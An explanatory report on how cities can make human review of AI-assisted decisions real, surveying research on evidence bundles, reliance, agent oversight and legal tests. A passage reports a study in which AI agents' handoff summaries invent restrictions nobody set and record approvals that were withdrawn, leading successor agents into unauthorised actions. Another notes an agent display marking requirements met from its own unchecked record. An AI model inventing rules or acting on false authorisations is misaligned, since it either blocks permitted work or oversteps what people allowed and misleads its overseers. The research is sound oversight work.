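The DGF-Bench results show that a city should test its software's records separately from the software's decisions. No expert judged the meaning of the quotations, so it is unknown how many of the faulty records would have misled a reviewer.

### Too little and too much

Reviewers cannot easily notice that a document is missing if the bundle never mentions it. The city can reduce this risk by making every field compulsory, so that the software cannot send a bundle with an empty field. If the software finds no contrary evidence, it should write "none found" and list where it looked, so that reviewers at least know the search took place.

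Sending the whole file avoids omissions but gives the officer much more to read. If the contract, annexes and emails come to 30,000 words, reading them at 250 words a minute would take two hours. That costs $240 if a 20-minute review costs $40. An officer with several cases would probably skim, and might miss the one sentence about the August audit.

A short bundle with links to the full file is better, but its usefulness depends on how the software chose the contents. Jarmak argues that selection helps only if reviewers can still reach the omitted material and inspect the rule that left it out. In the city's bundle, the officer could question a rule like "emails from the last 30 days that mention the certificate", but not one like "the most relevant emails".

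### Rules and approvals that summaries invent

Summaries can also add false information. When a long-running AI agent runs out of room for its history, it writes a handoff summary, discards most of the history and continues from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether these summaries contain restrictions or permissions that the record does not support. The agents worked on synthetic record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. A simple program flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers compared them with the ledger.

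On new examples of the test tasks, the AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 13 of 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B (1.2%) and 26 of 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b (2.4%). They confirmed false authorisations in 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's. The true rates could be higher, because the AI readers saw only flagged summaries. Two human readers who checked a sample from an earlier set also found unsupported statements more often than the AI readers did.

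In one task, a person approved a name change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still described the person as having approved it. An agent continuing from this summary made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced that sentence with neutral text, the agent did not make the change in any of four runs.

Across two sets of such reruns, replacing false authorisations cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu chose to combine those sets after seeing the results, and in a later set the number fell only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The effect of invented restrictions was less clear. In a test planned in advance, replacing them reduced the number of runs in which the next agent requested confirmation from 126 to 119 out of 148, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

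These were small models and the errors were rare, but a city handling 1,500 escalated cases a month would get 18 invented restrictions at a rate of 1.2%, and 36 at 2.4%. A reviewer might then enforce a rule the city never made. A false authorisation could be worse, for example if a summary recorded that the procurement director had approved the price exception when the director had only asked about it.

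The safest remedy is to copy the rule directly from the policy database and look up approvals in the approval record, so that neither field depends on a summary. Better instructions can also help. Chu's agents were originally given the vague instruction "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with one that specified where approval requirements come from cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on test tasks. Requests for approvals that the agents needed barely changed.

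### What signatures and hashes can prove

Someone may also alter a bundle after the decision. If the supplier's data leaks a year later, the city will need to know whether the officer saw the warning about the certificate or somebody added it afterwards.

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so the city can detect an alteration by recalculating the hash and comparing it with the original. This works only if the person who altered the file could not also replace the original hash. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that content. If the officer's signed decision includes the bundle's hash, nobody can later substitute another bundle without detection.

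Neither method reveals that someone has deleted a whole case. To detect that, the city needs a log to which software can only add entries. The log's operator regularly signs a single hash computed from the hashes of all the entries. If the operator later removed an old entry, the log would no longer match the earlier signed hash. An outside witness can also sign these hashes, which makes it harder for the operator to rewrite the log secretly.

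*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) combines these methods in bundles for messages between software agents at different organisations. A reviewer can check a bundle without access to the systems that produced it, and a written policy determines which proofs it must contain. The researchers built a prototype and tested it on 1,200 valid bundles from simulated healthcare cases. In a separate test with every check switched on, it rejected all 17 faulty cases. The researchers chose those faults, so the result shows that the checks catch known problems but not how well they would work against a determined attacker.

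| What the city checks | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The file's hash | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | Who wrote the file, or whether it is true |
| A digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this content | That the content is true, or that nobody stole the key |
| An entry in a signed log | The log contained this entry when the operator signed it | That the log is complete, or that anyone received the entry |
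| The time beside a signature | The time the signer recorded | The actual time, without an independent source |
| A receipt signed by the recipient | The recipient's key acknowledged the bundle | That the reviewer read or understood it |

A bundle can omit evidence even when every signature in it is valid. Alshammari and Bahsi point out that their checker detects a missing item only if it affects the evidence the policy requires. If the city's policy does not require contrary evidence, a bundle without the supplier's letter will pass. The city also has to keep trustworthy records of who each key belongs to, including the keys of officers who have since left.

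Signatures and hashes cannot detect a document that was false when it arrived. If the supplier sends a forged certificate, the hash will show that the forgery has not changed, and the officer's signature will show that it was in the bundle. Someone still has to check with the issuer to discover that it is a forgery.

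## What reviewers do with recommendations and evidence

A reviewer with a complete evidence bundle can still decide wrongly, and the software's recommendation can make this more or less likely. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation on a case the reviewer would have got right alone, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both errors, defines over-reliance more broadly, as accepting any wrong recommendation. The narrower definition is more useful to a city because it excludes mistakes the reviewer would have made without the recommendation. Measuring over-reliance this way requires a comparison with people who work without the software.

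### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no response, it can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Defendants respond in only 6% of its debt-collection cases, so court staff are usually the only people who check the company's documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates that the court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each case, in which they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements.

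The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid debts and tries to collect them. Law-student assistants checked each case against written guidelines, with a majority of three deciding whether it met each requirement. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a lawsuit filed too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount awarded. In 32%, the company should have had to correct its documents before winning a judgment. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample included in the audit, six of which had major defects.

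Lack of time probably explains many of these errors. The assistants took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, 30,000 cases a year would take about 7,000 hours, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes each.

Worledge and colleagues then built a tool, the Default Assistant, to speed up the review. For each requirement, a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out relevant quotations and tables from the company's documents. A program looks for each passage in the originals and discards any it cannot find. The model then uses the remaining passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and briefly explains why. The reviewer sees the quotations beside the recommendation and can open the page each one came from.

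To test the tool, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Those with the tool judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for the others, a gain of 5.3 percentage points before rounding. Students with the tool also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, about 37 seconds instead of 49.

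| Requirement | Right without the tool | Right with the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company proves the date of the last payment and sued in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| The company proves the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| The company proves the debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| The company proves who has owned the debt since then | 88% | 93% | 18% |
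| The file shows that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% |
| The file contains a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| The company requests no more than it originally claimed | 90% | 91% | 24% |

Only the first three gains in accuracy were statistically significant. They came on requirements that make a reviewer search a file of about 55 pages for a particular date, amount or address, and checking a quoted date is much quicker than finding it. The time savings were significant for every requirement except ownership and agreement to the debt. Agreement usually depends on one document that is easy to find, while ownership takes more reasoning.

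Students' decisions changed more than the small gain in the last row suggests. With the tool, they caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, compared with 11 without it, but they also wrongly rejected slightly more of the valid ones. They caught 9 of the 11 most serious defects with the tool and 8 without it, a difference too small to show that the tool would prevent wrongful judgments.

Students caught most of the tool's mistakes. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that students without the tool had judged correctly, which is over-reliance in the narrow sense. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and students more often made corrections because of right recommendations. The tool alone was right about 93% of the time, one percentage point below the students who used it, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence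 that the tool helped the students than that the students improved on the tool's accuracy.

The experiment's conditions differed from the court's. The students were new to the work and had ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have months of experience and four minutes. Both groups of students worked from a checklist that the court doesn't use, which may be why even those without the tool rejected more defective cases than the court had. With only four minutes, unaided reviewers might miss more defects, which would make the tool more valuable, but reviewers with the tool might stop opening the quoted pages. No group received recommendations without quotations, so the experiment does not show how much the quotations contributed. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court.

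### Two experiments with fraud analysts

The Los Angeles files were a fairly ordinary sample of cases. Fraud analysts at a large online retailer see harder cases, because software approves purchases with low risk scores, rejects those with high scores and sends people mainly the uncertain ones in between. Three professional analysts took part in two experiments on such purchases. Both experiments predate current language models and tested a conventional risk score.

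*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experiment. The analysts saw the transaction data alone, then with the risk score, and finally with both the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six facts that had most affected the score and whether each had raised or lowered it. The experiment compared three common methods of producing these lists: SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME.

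Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and a more realistic design. They used the real fraud rate of 15%, which the first team had raised to 50%. Analysts could also escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work. To test whether the content of an explanation mattered, they added lists of randomly chosen facts and lists of irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

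| What the analysts saw | 2021: right | 2021: time | 2022: right | 2022: time | 2022: escalated | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| With SHAP explanation | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% | 10.0% |
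| With LIME explanation | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| With random facts | Not tested | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant facts | Not tested | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% | 9.7% |

In 2021, the analysts were most accurate and slowest with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster, but their accuracy fell to barely better than a coin toss. Explanations seemed to restore some of the lost accuracy, though the improvement was not statistically significant.

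In 2022, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but explanations brought no measurable further improvement. SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations slowed the analysts down significantly. Random facts did about as well as real explanations, even though the analysts rated the information as poorer. The analysts felt sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone, 24% with the score and 36% with LIME, but the extra confidence from explanations did not come with better decisions.

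The different fraud rates explain part of the disagreement. Analysts who are used to fraud being fairly rare approve most purchases, which produces many more errors when half the purchases are fraudulent. If the analysts had made errors at their 2021 rates on a sample with 15% fraud, they would have been right about 77% of the time with the data alone, almost exactly the 2022 result. But the same calculation gives only 72% with the score, ten points below the 2022 result. The fraud rate explains why accuracy was higher in 2022, but not why the score helped in one experiment and hurt in the other.

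Chance may explain much of the rest. The 2021 experiment used 200 purchases for each of its first two stages, while the 2022 experiment used 500 per condition. The drop in accuracy in the 2021 experiment was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.08). Both teams introduced the data, score and explanations in a fixed order, so the effects of practice may have mixed with those of the information. The option to escalate also changed the task, because analysts no longer had to guess on the most doubtful purchases.

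Accuracy is also a poor measure when fraud is uncommon, since an analyst who approved every purchase in 2022 would have been right 85% of the time. Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated lost revenue. For a $100 purchase, they counted a $300 loss for approving a fraudulent purchase and an $80 loss for blocking a genuine customer, who might pay another way or never return. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest estimated loss, though the difference in losses could be due to chance.

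In all the experiments, a score sped up decisions. In 2022, it did so mostly by making analysts more willing to decide for themselves, rather than by helping them read faster. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalation, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. Losses did not measurably increase, but a city that shows scores to junior reviewers should check whether those reviewers still escalate cases that a senior colleague ought to see.

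### Highlights, summaries and longer explanations

Explanations gave the fraud analysts more to read, but highlighting can reduce the time a reviewer spends searching. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students questions about three legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and randomly gave them AI highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither.

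Students with highlighting took 941 seconds on average, 29.7% less than the 1,338 seconds taken by students without help. Summaries alone saved no significant time. Students who had both were faster than those with neither but slower than those with highlighting alone. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group, and students with highlighting were just as likely to read to the end of the document.

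This is probably because a one-sentence summary describes the case without showing where to find a particular fact. The Los Angeles tool gave a recommendation and showed where to find the evidence for it, and it too saved the most time when the reviewer had to search.

Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both judged ready to publish, a standard that 58 of 100 randomly selected complaints met. Their experiment therefore cannot show what happens when highlighting skips the decisive clause. In a parallel study, they found that highlighting did not change how students divided their time among the sections of a document. This is somewhat reassuring, but a city should still test its software on files where the highlighting misses something important.

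There is less evidence that longer explanations help. In an experiment in *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI model. Adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

Professional knowledge offers some protection from wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people outside the profession on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without any explanation, the tutors decided wrongly 66% of the time and the other group 76%. People who saw no suggestion did significantly better on the same questions. When the AI gave written reasons, the difference between the tutors and the other group was no longer significant. A city should therefore not assume that experienced staff will recognize a wrong answer when it comes with a well-written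 argument.

### Checking the work of an AI agent

An AI agent's work is harder to check than a single recommendation because any of its many steps may contain an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and records its actions and screenshots.

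In the first study, participants gave the agent three set tasks. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent failed to find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. Participants could all read the full record, but found it long and repetitive.

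The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main steps in order.
- **Citation:** a written account with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a list of the task's requirements, showing which the agent had met, and of the assumptions it had made.

Participants correctly judged 57% of results with the flowchart, 63% with the citations and 77% with the specification. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognised this 39%, 52% and 65% of the time. Tasks took almost nine minutes with the specification, compared with six and a half with the other displays. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is only suggestive. Participants' comments help explain the flowchart's poor result. They often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, even when the agent had carried out one of the steps badly.

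In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with links to the full record and compared this display with the ordinary one. Each participant judged four results with each display, and half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
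| Average confidence when they missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Two more correct judgments are not a meaningful improvement. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were more confident when they missed one. Green check marks may have contributed to this, because the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's own record listed it as met. A city's software would have the same weakness if it misread a certificate's date and put a green mark beside "current certificate".

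Twelve people are too few for precise estimates. Participants could also look up the answers themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Even so, the rise in confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how much reviewers like it or how sure they feel. The fraud analysts also became more confident without getting better results.

The participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which supports listing failed searches in the city's certificate bundle.

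### Recording a judgment before seeing the recommendation

One proposed remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers record a provisional answer before the software shows its recommendation. This gives them a reason to study the evidence first. It also lets the city see later how often a recommendation changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was right. However, reviewers may defend their first answer.

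*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted their initial answer, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. People who have already made up their minds therefore reject most bad advice, but also most good advice.

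Confidence adds to this resistance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants answered questions and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching by 42%, after controlling for which answers were right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave too little weight to AI advice. It compares this result with a 2023 study of radiologists, whose performance did not improve on average when they saw AI predictions.

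People who record their own answer first can also be influenced by the software. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing an AI's. On average, their final estimates were about halfway between the two, and time pressure strengthened the AI's influence. The experts could compromise because they were estimating a quantity. A procurement director who must approve or refuse cannot, so the yes-or-no tasks that Berger and colleagues studied are a better comparison for that decision.

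Confidence levels can help reviewers decide when to switch to an AI's answer if they distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) had 110 people answer first and then see the AI's advice. In four of its conditions the AI was right 66% of the time, but people's final accuracy ranged from 67% to 78%. They were more accurate when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A city that shows confidence levels to reviewers should first check that they make this distinction.

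Berger and colleagues propose keeping the judgments separate throughout. One person and the AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In simulations using the judgments in their datasets, this procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. When the AI was right, the second person gave the same answer 71% of the time, about twice as often as people had accepted correct advice that contradicted their own answer.

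The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. For the city's 1,500 escalated invoices a month, that would mean 330 to 735 extra reviews, or $13,200 to $29,400 at $40 each. A 4.45 percentage point gain in accuracy would produce about 67 more correct decisions a month. The extra reviews would be worthwhile if each mistake costs $1,000, but not if each costs $100.

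The gain may be much smaller for escalated cases. Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. The procedure is then right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

The first term is the chance that the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong but both people are right, and in the third, the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the procedure is right about 93% of the time. But if the AI is right only half the time, the formula simplifies to h, so the procedure is no more accurate than one person alone, even though the city would pay for a second reviewer in half of the cases.

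Assuming independence is also optimistic, because cases that mislead the software often mislead people too. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time. The procedure also did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones. It cannot work when the software has no answer to compare, as with the missing certificate.

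Having a single reviewer record a provisional decision and a one-line reason before opening the recommendation takes much less work. Whether this improves procurement decisions is still unknown. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see the recommendation either immediately or after recording an answer, then compare their errors on the same cases.

### Showing the evidence for both answers

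Reviewers could also read arguments for each possible answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people and difficult questions with two possible answers. Participants discussed the questions with a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Half first read its arguments for both answers. This did not improve overall accuracy, but it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

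That result is more encouraging for escalated cases than for routine ones, because the software is probably wrong more often when it is unsure. It also suggests that if a city showed two arguments for every invoice, reviewers would spend time reading arguments against thousands of correct answers.

Letting people do their own research is not a reliable alternative. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. A reviewer who starts from a recommendation may search mainly for evidence that it is right.

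*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) argues for software that helps people reach their own conclusions, and describes a proposal to replace recommendations with evidence for and against the person's judgment. For the missing certificate, an officer inclined to refuse would see the supplier's letter about its August audit, and one inclined to accept would see that the register still lists only the expired certificate. Some earlier evidence supports making reviewers reflect in this way. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li and colleagues found that explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved decisions in a test on predicting diabetes.

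The software may already have the contrary evidence but not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model classified the runs, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that a separate program should search the record for evidence against the software's conclusion before a case goes to a reviewer.

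### Cases that are harder than average

Tools that help reviewers find facts should also help in escalated cases, because a clause quoted from page 41 is as easy to check in a difficult file as in a simple one. But in many escalated cases, the hard part is the judgment the reviewer must make after gathering all the facts, such as whether a supplier's letter justifies signing before a certificate arrives. Neither the Los Angeles study nor the highlighting study measured whether its tools improved such judgments.

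The benefit of a recommendation is less likely to carry over to doubtful cases. The Los Angeles tool was right about 93% of the time on ordinary files, so students gained by following it. The purchases that the fraud analysts reviewed are a better guide to doubtful cases. Even with the score, the analysts caught only 49% of the fraud in 2022 and 25% in 2021. Three analysts can't represent every kind of reviewer, but their results give little reason to expect that reviewers could use a score or a list of reasons to resolve cases the software found uncertain.

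For questions with two possible answers, the figures from Berger and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly when showing reviewers the software's answer helps. Suppose reviewers switch to that answer in 34% of disagreements where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. Showing it then helps only if the software is right in more than 37% of disagreements (0.20/(0.34 + 0.20)). It was right in about 62% of disagreements in the ten datasets, but the share could be much lower among escalated cases. A city can measure that share if reviewers record their own answers before seeing the software's and someone later establishes which answers were right. Until then, the city has good reason to keep a recommended action out of the certificate bundle.

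Higher stakes may not make reviewers more sceptical. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people took longer to decide when more depended on the result. They also tended to follow wrong AI advice more often, although this difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers may therefore spend more time on a large contract without judging it more independently.

Most of these experiments were also short, while a city's reviewers may use the same software for years. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. It defines two effects that a short trial can miss. The habituation effect is the difference in results between people who have had assistance all along and people using it for the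 first time. The skilling effect is the difference, once assistance stops, between people who used to have it and people who never did. A procurement director who has agreed with 200 sound recommendations may read the next one less carefully than a law student reads a twelfth case, and may find it harder to decide alone when the software is down.

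## Real review and nominal approval

A city procurement director who has agreed with 200 of the software's recommendations in a row may have studied every file or opened none, and the city's approval records would look the same. If the director opened none, escalation delayed the purchases without adding any scrutiny beyond the software's.

A review is real if the reviewer is competent to judge the case, has enough time and the necessary information, has the authority to disagree, and bases decisions on the evidence. If any of these is missing, the approval is only nominal, meaning that a person signs the software's answer without properly reviewing it.

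### What a reviewer needs

To judge the missing security certificate competently, the security officer has to know that a certificate for the supplier's payroll product does not cover its records system. The officer also needs access to the register entry and the supplier's letter, and time to open them. Being qualified doesn't make up for a lack of time. The Los Angeles court's attorneys granted defective requests when they spent about four minutes on each case.

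The officer must also be free to refuse a purchase that a senior colleague wants. This authority may be only nominal. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a two-page memo and a meeting with the department head, most officers will learn to approve.

Effective review also depends on the reviewer's motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, who argue that an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (a reviewer should not be exhausted or drunk, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every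 answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, which gives a reviewer in that position a good reason to stop trying.

The last condition is that the reviewer uses these resources to respond to the evidence. One test is whether the officer would have been more willing to sign if the supplier's letter had named the auditor and enclosed the audit report. The officer did not review the file if nothing in it could have changed the decision.

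### Always agreeing and overriding at random

Suppose all 200 recommendations that the director accepted were right. A director who read every file carefully should have accepted them all, and this counts as real review if the director would have rejected a wrong one. A director who never opened a file would have the same record. A perfect agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether the review was real, unless some of the recommendations were wrong.

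Overriding one recommendation in five at random is not real review, even if the reviewer is a qualified expert with plenty of time. The overrides make the reviewer look more independent, but they have no connection with the files.

Let r be the share of recommendations that are wrong, k the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and s the share of right recommendations that the reviewer overrides. The override rate is then

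rk + (1 − r)s.

If the reviewer responds to the evidence, k is larger than s. If the reviewer overrides at random, k and s are equal, and if the reviewer always agrees, both are zero. The override rate combines k and s into one number, so a good reviewer and a random one can have the same rate.

Even a responsive reviewer can make decisions worse. When each recommendation is simply yes or no, review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong recommendations than they override right ones. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of them. In 1,000 cases, that prevents 16 errors, but overriding 17 of the 980 right recommendations would leave more errors than no review at all. This is another reason to send reviewers doubtful cases instead of routine ones.

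### Three legal tests

Some laws now specify what a person must know and be able to do before an automated decision counts as having human involvement or oversight.

| Law | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with official guidance | All the relevant data | Change the decision, with actual influence on the result | In application since May 2018 |
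| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | What the system can and cannot do, how to interpret its output, and the tendency to over-rely on it | Disregard, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, or stop it | Applies to the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 |
| California's privacy rules on automated decision-making | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information, and make or change the decision on that basis | In effect since January 2026; businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027 |

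Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Under guidance that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human review takes a decision outside this restriction only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A token gesture does not count, and neither does routinely applying the software's result without any real influence on it.

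The human reviewer's influence also matters when one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations relying on the article should check its current text.

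Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The rules for Annex III systems, which include those used in hiring, credit assessment and public benefits, were due to apply from August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

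California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing and employment. If a reviewer meets all the conditions in the table, the rules don't cover the technology, and the business avoids duties such as giving people notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

Article 22 of the GDPR and the California rules give organisations a reason to claim that a person was involved. Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes oversight a duty, so adding a reviewer does not exempt the system. None of the three sets a minimum review time. The GDPR guidance comes closest to requiring decisions that respond to the evidence, because its test is whether the reviewer had any actual influence on the result.

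None of these laws would govern the hypothetical city's records purchase. Article 22 protects people, not companies, Annex III does not list public procurement, and California's rules apply to businesses. The tests are still useful to the city, particularly for housing support claims.

### Cigna's bulk denials

The allegations against the US health insurer Cigna concern doctors who were qualified and authorized to decide. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in one month. A former company doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and former employees said that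 the doctors did not see patient records.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the doctors lacked both the time and the information to review each case. The figures do not show how many of the denials were wrong.

Cigna disputes this account. According to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), the company told a Connecticut court in March 2024 that the lawsuit there relied on a "misleading" news article and misunderstood its process. In its answer to a similar lawsuit in California, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal employee benefits law. The company has also said publicly that PxDx simply matches billing codes, and that the process does not deny anyone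 care because the claims are reviewed after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay. One patient in the investigation received a letter refusing to cover a $350 blood test.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the California case to proceed. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna had argued that it met this requirement because doctors used the software. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

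The ruling addressed whether the plaintiffs had a plausible case, not whether their allegations were true. Drozd let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, but he allowed them to amend the complaint. He also dismissed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna said that PxDx had not evaluated their insurance claims.

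According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a fourth plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving the other two plaintiffs' claims unaffected. Later that month, the two sides reported in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to file their request to represent a wider class of patients, with a trial set for 30 November 2027. The parties in the Connecticut case were also still gathering evidence, and neither court had decided whether Cigna's reviews were lawful.

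People who challenge such decisions may struggle to prove how an organisation made them. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that courts have let several similar lawsuits proceed, but that some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims. A city can avoid such disputes by recording, for each decision, which software produced the recommendation, which documents the reviewer opened and for how long.

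### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green argues that careless organisations are only part of the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies also make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can adopt software it could not otherwise justify, on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. If the software causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

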